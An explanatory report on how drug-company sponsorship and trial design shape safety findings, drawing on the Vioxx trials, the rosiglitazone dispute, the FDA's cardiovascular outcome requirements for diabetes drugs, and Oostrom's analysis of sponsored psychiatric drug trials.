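There was already some reason to worry about the heart. COX-1 also helps blood to clot, so a drug that doesn't block it lacks any protection against clots that the older painkillers provide. Laboratory studies had also found that rofecoxib and a similar drug made the body produce less prostacyclin, a substance that protects blood vessels. According to *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system*, these findings raised concerns before any clinical data were available.

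In 1999 Merck began a large trial called VIGOR to show that Vioxx (rofecoxib) was easier on the stomach. *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reports that 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 mg of Vioxx or 1,000 mg of naproxen a day, for a median of nine months. The dose of Vioxx was twice the highest the FDA had approved for long-term use, which made the trial a demanding test of stomach safety and may also have made any harm to the heart easier to see. The trial excluded people who had recently had a heart attack or stroke, and people who needed aspirin, which can itself cause ulcers.

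Vioxx did well on the outcomes its trial was designed to test. It relieved arthritis about as well as naproxen, and 56 patients taking it had a confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar event, compared with 121 on naproxen. But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx group had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group. The investigators knew the two drugs might differ in heart risk, and independent committees reviewed the heart events for a later meta-analysis, but the trial's design didn't include a separate analysis of them.

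VIGOR was also poorly suited to finding such a harm. Only about 1 in 1,000 patients on naproxen had a heart attack, so a trial of this size had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It found a difference because the gap happened to be much larger than a doubling.

The published paper presented the gap as a benefit of naproxen, which seemed to cut heart attacks by 80 percent. It also left out three heart attacks in patients on Vioxx. *Expression of Concern* (2005), by the journal's editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, reported that the submitted data included 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, when the full count was 20 and 4. With the full count, the risk on Vioxx was five times the risk on naproxen, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 20. An internal memo showed that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the three missing cases more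 than four months before publication. Someone had also deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before submission.

All three missing cases were in patients with no medical reason to take aspirin. The paper had reported no significant difference for these patients, which suggested that the danger was confined to people who should have been on aspirin. With the missing cases restored, this group had 12 cases against 4. The difference was still not statistically significant, but that did not show the drug was safe for these patients. The confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.9 to almost 13, so the trial could not rule out a nearly thirteenfold increase.

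### The naproxen explanation

VIGOR's investigators suggested that naproxen protects the heart as aspirin does, and that Vioxx has no effect on it. The trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group, as *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out. E1 had warned in 1995 that a trial against another active drug can't show how often an event would occur in patients taking neither drug.

But other evidence could test whether a protective effect of naproxen explained VIGOR's result. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) pooled observational studies and found that people on naproxen had about 14 percent fewer heart attacks. If that were the only difference between the drugs, VIGOR's 24 heart attacks should have split into about 13 on rofecoxib and 11 on naproxen. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as the actual 20 to 4 would have been about 1 in 400.

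The same analysis combined the randomised trials of Vioxx in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, the trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the risk of a heart attack on Vioxx was 2.3 times that on placebo or other painkillers (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). VIGOR must have supplied many of those heart attacks, so this did not independently confirm its result, but there was little sign that the increased risk depended on whether the control group took naproxen. The researchers concluded that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier, and asked why neither Merck nor the regulators had kept a running total.

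### ADVANTAGE

While VIGOR was under way, Merck ran a second trial of Vioxx against naproxen, called ADVANTAGE, which its chief scientist placed among the company's redundant marketing studies. Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008), in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial*, used internal documents from lawsuits to reconstruct its history. Merck's marketing division designed the trial to encourage doctors to prescribe the new drug, and also collected and analysed the data. The company didn't tell the patients, the doctors or the ethics committees about the trial's marketing purpose. The trial "may be a seeding study", according to an internal e-mail quoted in Pink Sheet's *Merck denys Vioxx seeding study claims*. A seeding study exists mainly to get doctors used to a drug.

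ADVANTAGE had more than 5,500 patients at 600 sites, according to *Bad seed?* (2008), or about nine per site, which is close to the ratio in the German studies. Many of the doctors were family physicians new to research, and ABC7 New York reported that they received a kit on how to talk to other doctors about Vioxx. After the drug was approved, Merck tracked how often the doctors prescribed it and a competing drug, according to NEJM Clinician.

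Merck replied that ADVANTAGE was a randomised, double-blind trial designed to answer a legitimate question about how Vioxx performed in ordinary osteoarthritis patients seen by family doctors. It accused Hill and colleagues, who had been paid consultants to people suing the company, of picking out the documents that suited them. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that legal documents give an incomplete picture. But a randomised, blinded trial can still be run for marketing, so Merck's description of the design doesn't answer the charge. ADVANTAGE also shows that a company will pay for thousands of extra patients when it has a commercial reason to.

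### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck designed APPROVe, the trial that ended Vioxx's sales, to test whether the drug could prevent bowel growths called polyps from coming back, not to study its effects on the heart. In the trial, 2,586 people who had already had polyps took Vioxx or a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other events caused by clots. That was 1.5 events per 100 patients a year compared with 0.78, a relative risk of 1.92. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004, after five years on sale.

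APPROVe had fewer than a third as many patients as VIGOR, yet it settled the question. It had a placebo group, so nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen. It also followed people for longer and counted more kinds of event, so it had 72 events to compare, while VIGOR had 24. The power to detect a harm depends mainly on the number of events, and a longer trial can produce more of them than a larger but shorter one.

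*Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* reports that the difference became statistically significant only after 18 months. Even a steady increase in risk takes time to become significant, because enough events have to accumulate, so the delay doesn't show that Vioxx was safe for the first year and a half. VIGOR found a large difference at a median of nine months, and the 2004 meta-analysis found little evidence that the relative risk depended on the length of the trial.

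### Too small by design, or never asked to be larger?

A company could submit data on 1,500 patients whether it wanted to hide a harm or had never thought about it. Before approval, the innocent explanation is usually enough to account for the number. Duijnhoven and colleagues say that the size of a drug's programme depends mainly, and perhaps entirely, on how many patients the company needs to show that the drug works. Regulators accept the resulting numbers. Nobody can calculate how many patients it would take to find a particular harm if nobody suspects it.

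The fact that industry trials are often larger than academic ones is only weak evidence against the idea that companies keep trials small on purpose. Companies need large trials to show a benefit, and universities often can't afford them, so companies would run the larger trials whether or not they wanted to find harms. Vaccine makers test their products in far more people, a median of 9,772 in the sample that Bouwman and colleagues studied. This shows that large programmes are possible, but vaccine trials also have to be large to show a benefit, since few participants would have caught the disease even without the vaccine.

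Studies of inhaled steroids, the standard preventive treatment for asthma, offer better evidence of deliberate or at least convenient design. *Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies* (Nieto et al., 2007) compared 275 studies funded by the drug's manufacturer with 229 without company funding. Of the manufacturers' studies, 35 percent found a statistically significant side effect, compared with 65 percent of the others. When the researchers accounted for design features such as dose, the gap almost disappeared (ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.77 to 1.15). So the manufacturers' studies seem to have found fewer side effects because of how they were designed, rather than because staff overlooked or concealed them.

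This doesn't prove that the manufacturers chose those designs to avoid finding side effects. Independent researchers may have used higher doses because they were investigating side effects, while the companies were testing whether the drug controlled asthma at a normal dose. It is harder to excuse how the results were described, because among studies that found a significant increase in side effects, those with company funding were 3.7 times as likely to call the drug "safe".

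By 2000 at the latest, Merck and the regulators knew that Vioxx might harm the heart, so lack of suspicion can't explain why no trial was designed to test this afterwards. Such a trial wouldn't have had to be unusually large. If the drug doubled the rate of clot-related events from the 0.78 per 100 patients a year seen on placebo in APPROVe, a trial would need about 65 events to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. That would take about 5,600 patients followed for a year, hardly more than the 5,400 patient-years in VIGOR. Merck couldn't have kept people with painful arthritis on a placebo for that long, but it could have recruited people who didn't need a painkiller, as it did in APPROVe, and made heart attacks the main outcome instead of polyps.

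## What happened when the FDA required heart-safety trials of diabetes drugs?

In December 2008 the FDA began asking the makers of all new type 2 diabetes drugs to show that their drugs did not cause too many heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Companies had seldom run large trials that count these events, called cardiovascular outcome trials, for diabetes drugs before then, but they ran them routinely afterwards. The change is therefore a good test of how sponsors respond when a regulator demands evidence of safety.

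### Rosiglitazone

The new policy followed a dispute over rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia. The FDA approved it in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. Lower blood sugar helps protect the eyes, kidneys and nerves of people with diabetes, but most of them die of cardiovascular disease. GSK's early trials were too small to show how the drug affected the heart. There was some reason to worry, because the higher dose raised LDL cholesterol by almost 19 percent and the drug could trigger heart failure in susceptible patients.

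*Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) combined 42 randomised trials, many of them unpublished but summarised on GSK's website. The odds ratio for a heart attack on rosiglitazone was 1.43 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), which means about 43 percent more heart attacks because they were rare. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74).

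Nissen and Wolski compared patients only with others in the same trial, because adding up the totals across trials makes the other drugs look worse than they were. The totals seem to contradict their finding, since 86 of the 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone had a heart attack (0.55 percent), compared with 72 of the 12,283 in the control groups (0.59 percent). But patients in a long trial have more time to have a heart attack, and ADOPT, one of the longest, had twice as many patients in its control groups as on rosiglitazone.

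Critics' objection to the small number of events was stronger. Most of the trials had no independent committee to check which patients had really had a heart attack, so a few changed diagnoses could have altered the result. The analysis also left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular causes, because an odds ratio can't use them. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, added 12 such trials using a method that could include them, and the p-value for heart attacks rose to 0.06. When they instead kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the groups, the p-value fell to 0.01. The evidence was about as strong as a p-value near 0.05 suggests, whether the exact figure was above or below 0.05, and almost all the estimates pointed towards harm. Meta-analyses by GSK and the FDA supported the original finding.

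### The trial that was supposed to settle it

European regulators had asked in 2000 for a long-term heart study of rosiglitazone. GSK paid for the resulting trial, RECORD, which gave 4,447 patients either rosiglitazone plus one older diabetes drug or two older drugs. The trial was designed to show noninferiority, with an upper limit of 1.20 for the hazard ratio.

The margin was strict, but other features made the trial less informative. Patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. The investigators expected 11 percent of the control group to have an event each year, but *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2007), an interim report, put the actual rate at 3.1 percent. This cut the trial's projected power from 99 to 70 percent. The protocol excluded people with heart failure or a recent cardiovascular hospital stay, and only about one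 patient in six had a history of heart disease caused by narrowed arteries.

The primary endpoint also counted any cardiovascular hospital admission, including some unrelated to the drug, such as those for faulty heart valves. Home and colleagues acknowledged that this made noninferiority easier to show. In the interim data, fewer than a fifth of the control group's events were heart attacks, so a drug that caused 43 percent more heart attacks and changed nothing else would have raised the total number of events by only about 8 percent, well within the noninferiority margin.

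*Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reported final results of 321 primary events on rosiglitazone and 323 in the control group, a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), an interval that includes both no increase and the 43 percent increase in the meta-analysis. Heart failure was twice as common on rosiglitazone, with 61 cases against 29.

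Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, examined patient records from the RECORD trial and concluded that the reporting problems he found favoured rosiglitazone by four to one, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. Medical Xpress (2010) reported that he would have rejected the trial's design in advance as "inappropriate and biased". In September 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients who couldn't control their diabetes with other drugs, and European regulators ordered it off the market the same day. The FDA also halted TIDE, a GSK trial comparing rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, a related drug, and with a placebo.

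The FDA then asked for an independent review of RECORD. Researchers at Duke University reclassified the events without knowing who had taken which drug, and got much the same result. This kind of review can correct wrong diagnoses but can't find heart attacks that nobody reported. Marciniak objected that the researchers still depended on data supplied by the people who had run the trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Avandia review by FDA examines whether dangers were overdrawn* (2013).

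In November 2013 the FDA lifted the main restrictions on rosiglitazone, saying that RECORD did not confirm the 2007 warning and that its concern was "considerably reduced" (American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). RECORD didn't rule out the risk either. Fourteen years after approval, and after trials in tens of thousands of patients, it was still uncertain whether rosiglitazone caused heart attacks.

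### What the 2008 guidance required

FDA (2018), a background paper for the agency's advisers, lists several worries besides rosiglitazone. In trials of muraglitazar, which never reached the market, 1.5 percent of patients given the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.7 percent of the control groups. In the ACCORD trial, 257 patients died under very tight control of blood sugar, compared with 203 under ordinary control. A drug could evidently improve blood sugar, the usual surrogate, without making patients safer.

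In its December 2008 guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus*, the FDA set two limits on the upper end of the two-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of cardiovascular risk on the new drug to risk in the control group.

- Before applying for approval, the company should show that the upper end is below 1.8.
- If it lies between 1.3 and 1.8 and the drug otherwise merits approval, the company must generally run a trial after approval to show that it is below 1.3. If it is already below 1.3, a further trial usually isn't necessary.

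The FDA would not be reassured by a best estimate of 1.5 for the ratio, even if the upper end of the interval were below 1.8. It also asked companies to include older and sicker patients, to have a blinded committee judge the events, and to follow patients for longer than the usual three to six months, for example for at least two years.

The number of events needed depends on the limit. If the drug has no effect on risk and the two groups are equal in size, a trial with a 90 percent chance of meeting the limit needs

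events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln limit)²

The 1.28 corresponds to 90 percent power, which requires about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and about 610 for a limit of 1.3. Companies designed their trials around these numbers. Novo Nordisk planned for at least 122 events in SUSTAIN-6, its pre-approval heart trial of semaglutide, and EXAMINE, a trial of Takeda's drug alogliptin, collected 621.

If 1 percent of patients have an event each year, a trial needs about 61,000 patient-years to record 610 events. At 3.5 percent a year, it needs about 17,400, so companies had their own reason to recruit the high-risk patients the FDA wanted.

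A small safety trial usually favors the company, but the 2008 guidance also changed that, because a trial with few events has a confidence interval too wide to meet the FDA's limits. With 40 events split equally between two groups, for example, the interval would run from 0.54 to 1.86, and its upper end would exceed even the looser limit.

A drug that raised cardiovascular risk by 10 percent would still pass the 1.3 limit about half the time in a trial with 610 events. Rosiglitazone might have passed too. In RECORD's interim data, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke combined was 0.97, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 1.29. Fewer deaths and strokes offset the extra heart attacks, and the combined measure didn't include heart failure.

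### What the trials found

The table covers six of the trials. Each hazard ratio is for the trial's main outcome, a composite of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. In TECOS, the composite also included hospital stays for unstable angina.

| Trial | Drug and comparator | Patients | Median follow-up | Hazard ratio | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53 (2013) | Saxagliptin, placebo | 16,492 | 2.1 years | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) | No overall increase, but more heart failure |
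| EXAMINE (2013) | Alogliptin, placebo | 5,380 | 1.5 years | 0.96 (upper limit 1.16) | No overall increase |
| TECOS (2015) | Sitagliptin, placebo | 14,671 | 3.0 years | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) | No increase, including in heart failure |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME (2015) | Empagliflozin, placebo | 7,020 | 3.1 years | 0.86 (0.74–0.99) | Fewer events and deaths |
| LEADER (2016) | Liraglutide, placebo | 9,340 | 3.8 years | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) | Fewer events and deaths |
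| CAROLINA (2019) | Linagliptin, glimepiride | 6,033 | 6.3 years | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) | No difference |

Three of these drugs were far enough along by 2008 to allow a before-and-after comparison. According to the FDA's background paper, there were 40 cardiovascular events in saxagliptin's original programme, 38 in liraglutide's and 18 in alogliptin's. Their outcome trials, which had to test heart safety, had 1,222, 1,302 and 621. This fits economic theory, which predicts that companies will seldom run large safety trials until a regulator makes them a condition of sale. Pioglitazone is a partial exception, because its sponsors had tested it in 5,238 high-risk patients in a trial published in 2005. But they were looking for a benefit, which gave them another reason to run a large trial.

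The larger trials also found effects that the original programmes could not have detected. In SAVOR-TIMI 53, 3.5 percent of patients on saxagliptin went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8 percent on placebo, or about one extra patient in every 140 over two years. The hazard ratio was 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51). Heart failure was one of many secondary outcomes, so the increase may be due to chance. EXAMINE, a smaller and shorter trial, found a similar increase with alogliptin, a drug of the same class, but the difference wasn't significant. In 2016 the FDA added a warning about heart failure to the labels of both drugs.

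TECOS found no such increase for sitagliptin, a third drug in the class. Different committees had judged the events in SAVOR-TIMI 53 and TECOS, which might have explained the discrepancy. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* tested this by having the group behind SAVOR-TIMI 53 rejudge a large sample of TECOS events. The two committees disagreed on 173 of 998 possible cases of heart failure, but the comparison between sitagliptin and placebo hardly changed. The remaining explanations are that the drugs differ, that the patients differed, or that the saxagliptin result was partly due to chance.

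Most surprisingly, some of the drugs protected patients. Empagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, 3.7 percent of patients taking it died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9 percent on placebo, and about a third fewer were hospitalized for heart failure. It didn't clearly reduce heart attacks, and strokes were slightly more common. GLP-1 receptor agonists mimic a gut hormone. One of them, liraglutide, reduced cardiovascular deaths by 22 percent. Another, semaglutide, significantly reduced cardiovascular events in SUSTAIN-6, which Novo Nordisk had planned only to rule out a large increase in them.

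The FDA approved both empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing cardiovascular risk in some people with diabetes, which gave their makers a new claim to advertise. Companies therefore had a reason to run cardiovascular trials even if the FDA stopped requiring them.

### What the companies still chose

The FDA set the standard of proof, but each company still wrote its own protocol. Most companies compared their drug with a placebo, adding each to usual care. Doctors could adjust patients' other diabetes drugs, and the placebo groups often ended up taking more of them. The trials therefore compared two ways of managing diabetes rather than a drug with no treatment. This design is a reasonable way to test whether adding the drug harms the heart, but it doesn't show which drug a doctor should add.

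Comparing the results of separate trials is also risky. EXAMINE enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack or unstable angina, while LEADER also included people with no history of heart disease. LEADER found a benefit for liraglutide, but ELIXA, a trial of the related drug lixisenatide, found none. ELIXA had fewer events than LEADER (805 versus 1,302), followed patients for about a year and a half less, and enrolled only people with recent heart trouble. The FDA's reviewers couldn't say whether the drugs, the designs or chance explained the difference.

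Most of the trials ended once enough cardiovascular events had occurred, which happened quickly in high-risk patients. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* (Schnell, Rydén and colleagues, 2016) describes the typical design as a short noninferiority trial in such patients. But someone who starts a diabetes drug at 45 may take it for decades. A trial of two or three years in people in their sixties with damaged arteries is poor at detecting harms that develop slowly, and it may also miss slow-developing benefits.

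CAROLINA was unusual in comparing a new drug, linagliptin, with another active drug. The sponsors, Boehringer Ingelheim and Eli Lilly, chose glimepiride, a cheap drug from an old class, the sulfonylureas. In a study published in 1970, cardiovascular deaths had been about two and a half times as common on another sulfonylurea as on diet alone, and doctors had argued about the class's safety ever since. If glimepiride did harm the heart, linagliptin had a good chance of doing better in the trial.

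In the CAROLINA trial, linagliptin was no better than glimepiride, a cheaper drug, at preventing major cardiovascular events. The result largely removed the suspicion that glimepiride harms the heart. Low blood sugar was far less common with linagliptin, affecting 11 percent of patients compared with 38 percent of those on glimepiride.

Other companies had good reasons to avoid this design. Matching a drug suspected of harm can't easily satisfy the regulator, because both drugs may be harmful. The makers of linagliptin also ran a separate placebo-controlled trial. If the old drug protects the heart, the new one can fail the trial without doing any harm. CAROLINA's patients were also at lower risk than those in most of the other trials and needed more than six years of follow-up. A company that only has to meet the 1.3 limit gains little from the extra time and risk.

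Once existing drugs are known to save lives, a placebo becomes harder to justify and a new drug needs to compete with them. In SURPASS-CVOT, published in 2025, Lilly compared tirzepatide with dulaglutide, a GLP-1 drug that had already reduced cardiovascular events in a placebo-controlled trial. The hazard ratio was 0.92 (0.83 to 1.01), which established noninferiority but not superiority. Lilly sells both drugs, so it had less to lose than a company testing its product against a competitor's.

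### Cost, delay and the 2020 replacement

Critics of the 2008 guidance argued that it made companies spend heavily to investigate a risk that most of the drugs showed no sign of posing. The six trials in the table enrolled about 59,000 people and followed them for roughly 180,000 patient-years. If each patient-year cost $5,000, the trials would have cost $900 million.

Some patients also had to wait longer for new drugs. In 2009 the FDA asked Takeda for more heart data on alogliptin. It approved the drug in 2013, three years after Japan did, although a later request for liver data caused part of the delay. Novo Nordisk's long-acting insulin degludec went on sale in Europe in 2013, but the FDA wanted a heart trial first and didn't approve the drug until 2015. Neither drug turned out to raise cardiovascular risk overall.

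By October 2018, companies had completed eight outcome trials under the guidance, and none had found an increase in the main cardiovascular endpoint. This is limited evidence about the safety of future drugs, because even if 10 percent of new diabetes drugs raised the risk, there would be a 43 percent chance that eight in a row did not. The requirement may also have deterred companies from developing riskier drugs, in which case it was partly responsible for the good results. However, the benefits of empagliflozin and liraglutide are a weak argument for requiring companies to test every drug for harm, since companies could look for benefits voluntarily.

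The FDA's advisers voted by only 10 to 9 that month to keep a requirement for all new diabetes drugs. In March 2020 the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a different approach in FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The draft no longer asks every company to rule out a set increase in cardiovascular risk. Instead, it recommends a minimum amount of experience with the drug before approval:

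- 4,000 patient-years in phase 3 trials, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years
- at least 600 patients with cardiovascular disease, 600 over the age of 65 and 500 with moderate or severe kidney disease, though one patient can count in more than one group

This is much more than the international minimum of 100 patients treated for a year, and the FDA can still ask for a heart trial if it sees a warning sign. But this standard requires less evidence about heart safety than the old rules did. If 1 percent of control patients have an event each year and the control group is as large as the treated group, a programme of the minimum size would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 30 percent increase in risk. A company could once again meet the requirement with a study too small to find a moderate harm.

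In May 2026, more than six years after the FDA withdrew the old guidance, the agency's web page still listed the replacement as a draft, "not for implementation".

### Asthma inhalers and tofacitinib

The FDA has also required large safety trials of other drugs, including long-acting beta-agonists, which are inhaled to keep the airways open. In an earlier trial, 13 of about 13,000 patients taking one of these drugs, salmeterol, died of asthma, compared with 3 of about 13,000 on placebo. Doctors suspected that the danger came from using the drug without an inhaled steroid, which treats the underlying inflammation. In 2011 the FDA ordered the manufacturers to compare inhalers containing both drugs with inhaled steroids alone, and to count deaths, intubations and hospital stays caused by asthma.

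The companies that ran the asthma inhaler trials coordinated their protocols with the FDA, so researchers could pool the results, which is much harder with the diabetes trials. Among about 36,000 teenagers and adults, 119 had a serious asthma event on the combination inhaler and 108 on the steroid alone, a relative risk of 1.09 (0.83 to 1.43). Patients on the combination also had fewer asthma attacks. Only two patients died of asthma, both on the combination, so the trials gave much better evidence about hospital stays than about deaths. The FDA removed its most prominent warning from the combination inhalers in 2017.

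In the third case, the sponsor's drug did worse than its comparator. When the FDA approved Pfizer's arthritis drug tofacitinib in 2012, it required a trial against TNF inhibitors, the drugs that many patients would otherwise take. Pfizer enrolled 4,362 people aged 50 or over who had at least one cardiovascular risk factor and followed them for a median of four years. Among those on tofacitinib, 3.4 percent had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, and 4.2 percent developed cancer. Among those on a TNF inhibitor, the figures were 2.5 and 2.9 percent.

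The hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 1.33, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.94. The trial had to rule out a ratio of 1.8, so it failed, although in an ordinary comparison Pfizer could have reported no significant difference. It also failed to rule out 1.8 for cancer, where the ratio was 1.48 (1.04 to 2.09). Without a placebo group, the trial couldn't show whether tofacitinib caused the extra events or TNF inhibitors prevented some, but the difference matters either way to a doctor choosing between them.

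In 2021 the FDA told doctors to reserve tofacitinib for patients who had tried a TNF inhibitor without success or couldn't tolerate one. It applied the same restriction to two related drugs, baricitinib and upadacitinib, whose makers had not run a comparable trial.

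## How much of the sponsor's advantage comes from design?

The Vioxx and tofacitinib trials show that design can determine whether anyone notices a harm. It is harder to say how much of the sponsors' usual advantage comes from design, because companies may also test better drugs or publish mainly the trials that went well. In the most careful attempt to separate these causes, unpublished trials accounted for most of the advantage. But that study covered only psychiatric drugs, and its method left out some of the most important design choices.

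### The same two drugs under different funders

In a 2024 paper in the Journal of Political Economy, Oostrom compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. The sample contains 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Wyeth, for example, introduced the antidepressant venlafaxine (Effexor) in 1993 and later funded trials against Eli Lilly's fluoxetine (Prozac). Venlafaxine did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding. If funding made no difference, a split at least this favourable to Wyeth would occur by chance about one time in eight, so this pair of drugs alone is weak evidence that funding matters.

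The sponsor's advantage is the gap between a drug and its comparator in trials where the drug's maker was involved, minus the gap in trials where it was not. In trials involving paroxetine's maker, 47 percent of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31 percent on placebo, a gap of 16 points. Without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, a gap of 2 points, so the sponsor's advantage was 14 points. That estimate is fragile because the maker was uninvolved in only one paroxetine trial. But of the 42 comparisons Oostrom could make this way, 31 favoured the sponsor.

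To combine the comparisons, Oostrom fitted an equation of this form:

efficacy = β × sponsored + a constant for each drug in each pair + adjustments for year and rating scale + error

"Sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not, and β is the sponsorship effect. Because each pair has its own constants, the equation compares venlafaxine's results in one trial against fluoxetine only with its results in other trials against fluoxetine. Efficacy is measured in standard deviations, relative to the placebo or the less effective drug.

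The average relative efficacy was 0.35, and the maker's involvement added 0.17 (confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.27), about half the average. The effect was 0.16 in comparisons that included trials without industry funding, and 0.25 in comparisons between industry-funded trials only. A larger effect in industry-only comparisons makes sense, because each company wants its own drug to do better, while a university usually has no preference.

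Some of the advantage may come from timing. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average, and a drug can look unusually good in early trials because companies tend to continue with drugs that had lucky results. Adjusting for the time since approval reduced the effect to 0.14. It fell to 0.10 when Oostrom gave larger trials more weight or left out trials from before 1991. For antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which could be due to chance.

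### What the 4 percent figure measures

Oostrom then tested whether sponsors had chosen conditions that suited their drugs. Oostrom predicted how well each drug would have done in each trial based on the number of patients, the length of the trial, the dose, the dropout rate, and the patients' age, sex and initial severity. Based on these factors, sponsored drugs would have done only 0.006 standard deviations better, about 4 percent of the sponsorship effect.

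The confidence interval for that share runs from −38 to 45 percent, so the measured features could explain almost half of the advantage, or they could have worked against the sponsors. The proportion of women was also missing for 45 percent of the treatment groups, and Oostrom filled such gaps with averages, which can hide a feature's real influence.

The data included only the starting or minimum dose, not the upper limits that Heres and colleagues found suspicious in some antipsychotic trials. Oostrom also had no data on patients' other illnesses, their willingness to take their tablets, or how closely staff monitored them.

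A dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy, shows how much the choice of patients can matter, since two opposing results could each be correct for the patients studied. In 1996 an independent meta-analysis found that the herb worked better than a placebo in mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant sertraline (Zoloft), later backed a trial that found it ineffective in major depression. The Pfizer-backed researchers criticised the earlier work for using antidepressant doses that were too low and blinding that may not have worked. Critics replied that the patients in the new trial were so depressed that even the herb's strongest supporters wouldn't have expected it to help.

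The method also takes three of the company's main choices out of view:

- The comparator is the same in all the trials being compared. If a company tests its drug only against a weak rival, the equation compares those trials only with other trials against the same weak rival.
- The endpoint is nearly always the same too, because Oostrom used a standard measure for each type of drug. For antidepressants, it was the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, after about eight weeks.
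- The number of patients affects a trial's power, but it doesn't usually change the average size of the effect.

The 4 percent figure describes a few features of trials that already share a comparator and endpoint, so it doesn't mean that design as a whole explains 4 percent of the sponsors' advantage.

Oostrom's *Online Appendix* examines the choice of comparator separately, measuring each comparator's effectiveness by its results in other trials. A given drug was tested against comparators that were 0.13 standard deviations less effective when its maker was involved. This fits the prediction that companies choose comparators their drugs can beat, although the comparators include placebos, which companies may have had good scientific reasons to use.

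Weaker comparators did not clearly increase the sponsors' measured advantage. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of about 0.18 both when comparing trials of the same set of treatments and when comparing trials of the same drug against any comparator. This may be because patients on the sponsor's drug also improved less in placebo-controlled trials. In the antidepressant comparisons, 47 percent of patients on sponsored drugs responded in trials against a placebo and 65 percent in trials against another drug.

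### The trials that nobody published

Oostrom also had data on 77 unpublished trials. When a drug's maker was involved, a result one standard deviation better raised the probability of publication by about 15 percentage points. Without the maker's involvement, the increase was about 3 points, which could be due to chance. In the unpublished trials, the same drugs did worse when their makers were involved than when they weren't, so including these trials reduces the sponsorship effect.

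The size of the reduction depends on how many other trials are missing. Oostrom found 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, but the sample had results for only 23 percent of them. This suggests that researchers ran about four trials for every one in the sample. The table shows the reduction under different assumptions.

| Trials included | Fall in the sponsorship effect | Effect that remains |
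|---|---|---|
| Published trials only | None | 0.17 |
| Each known unpublished trial added once | 20% | About 0.14 |
| Each known unpublished trial counted four times | About 50% | About 0.09 |
| Each counted 19 times, so that the sample is four times its original size | About 90% | About 0.02 |

The last two rows assume that the missing trials went as badly for sponsors as the 77 that Oostrom found. Some may have stopped early because they couldn't recruit enough patients, or had no company sponsor. The estimate of four trials for every one in the sample comes from registrations after 2005, but the average trial in the sample dates from 2001. Oostrom calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and reports large standard errors.

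Trial registration provides separate evidence. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that from 2005 they would publish only trials registered in advance, which made it harder to hide a failed trial. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. It was close to zero among registered trials, but these included only 12 percent of the treatment groups in the sample.

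A company can register a trial designed to favour its drug as easily as a fair one. If its choice of doses and patients were the main cause of the advantage, registration alone should have made little difference. The fall in the advantage therefore supports the explanation based on selective publication. But a 2007 US law also required companies to report many results, and attitudes to disclosure were changing at the same time.

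Evidence from medicine more broadly is less clear. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* compared registered and unregistered trials within 37 meta-analyses. Unregistered trials tended to report larger benefits, with a ratio of 0.85, but the confidence interval (0.67 to 1.08) included 1, which would mean no difference.

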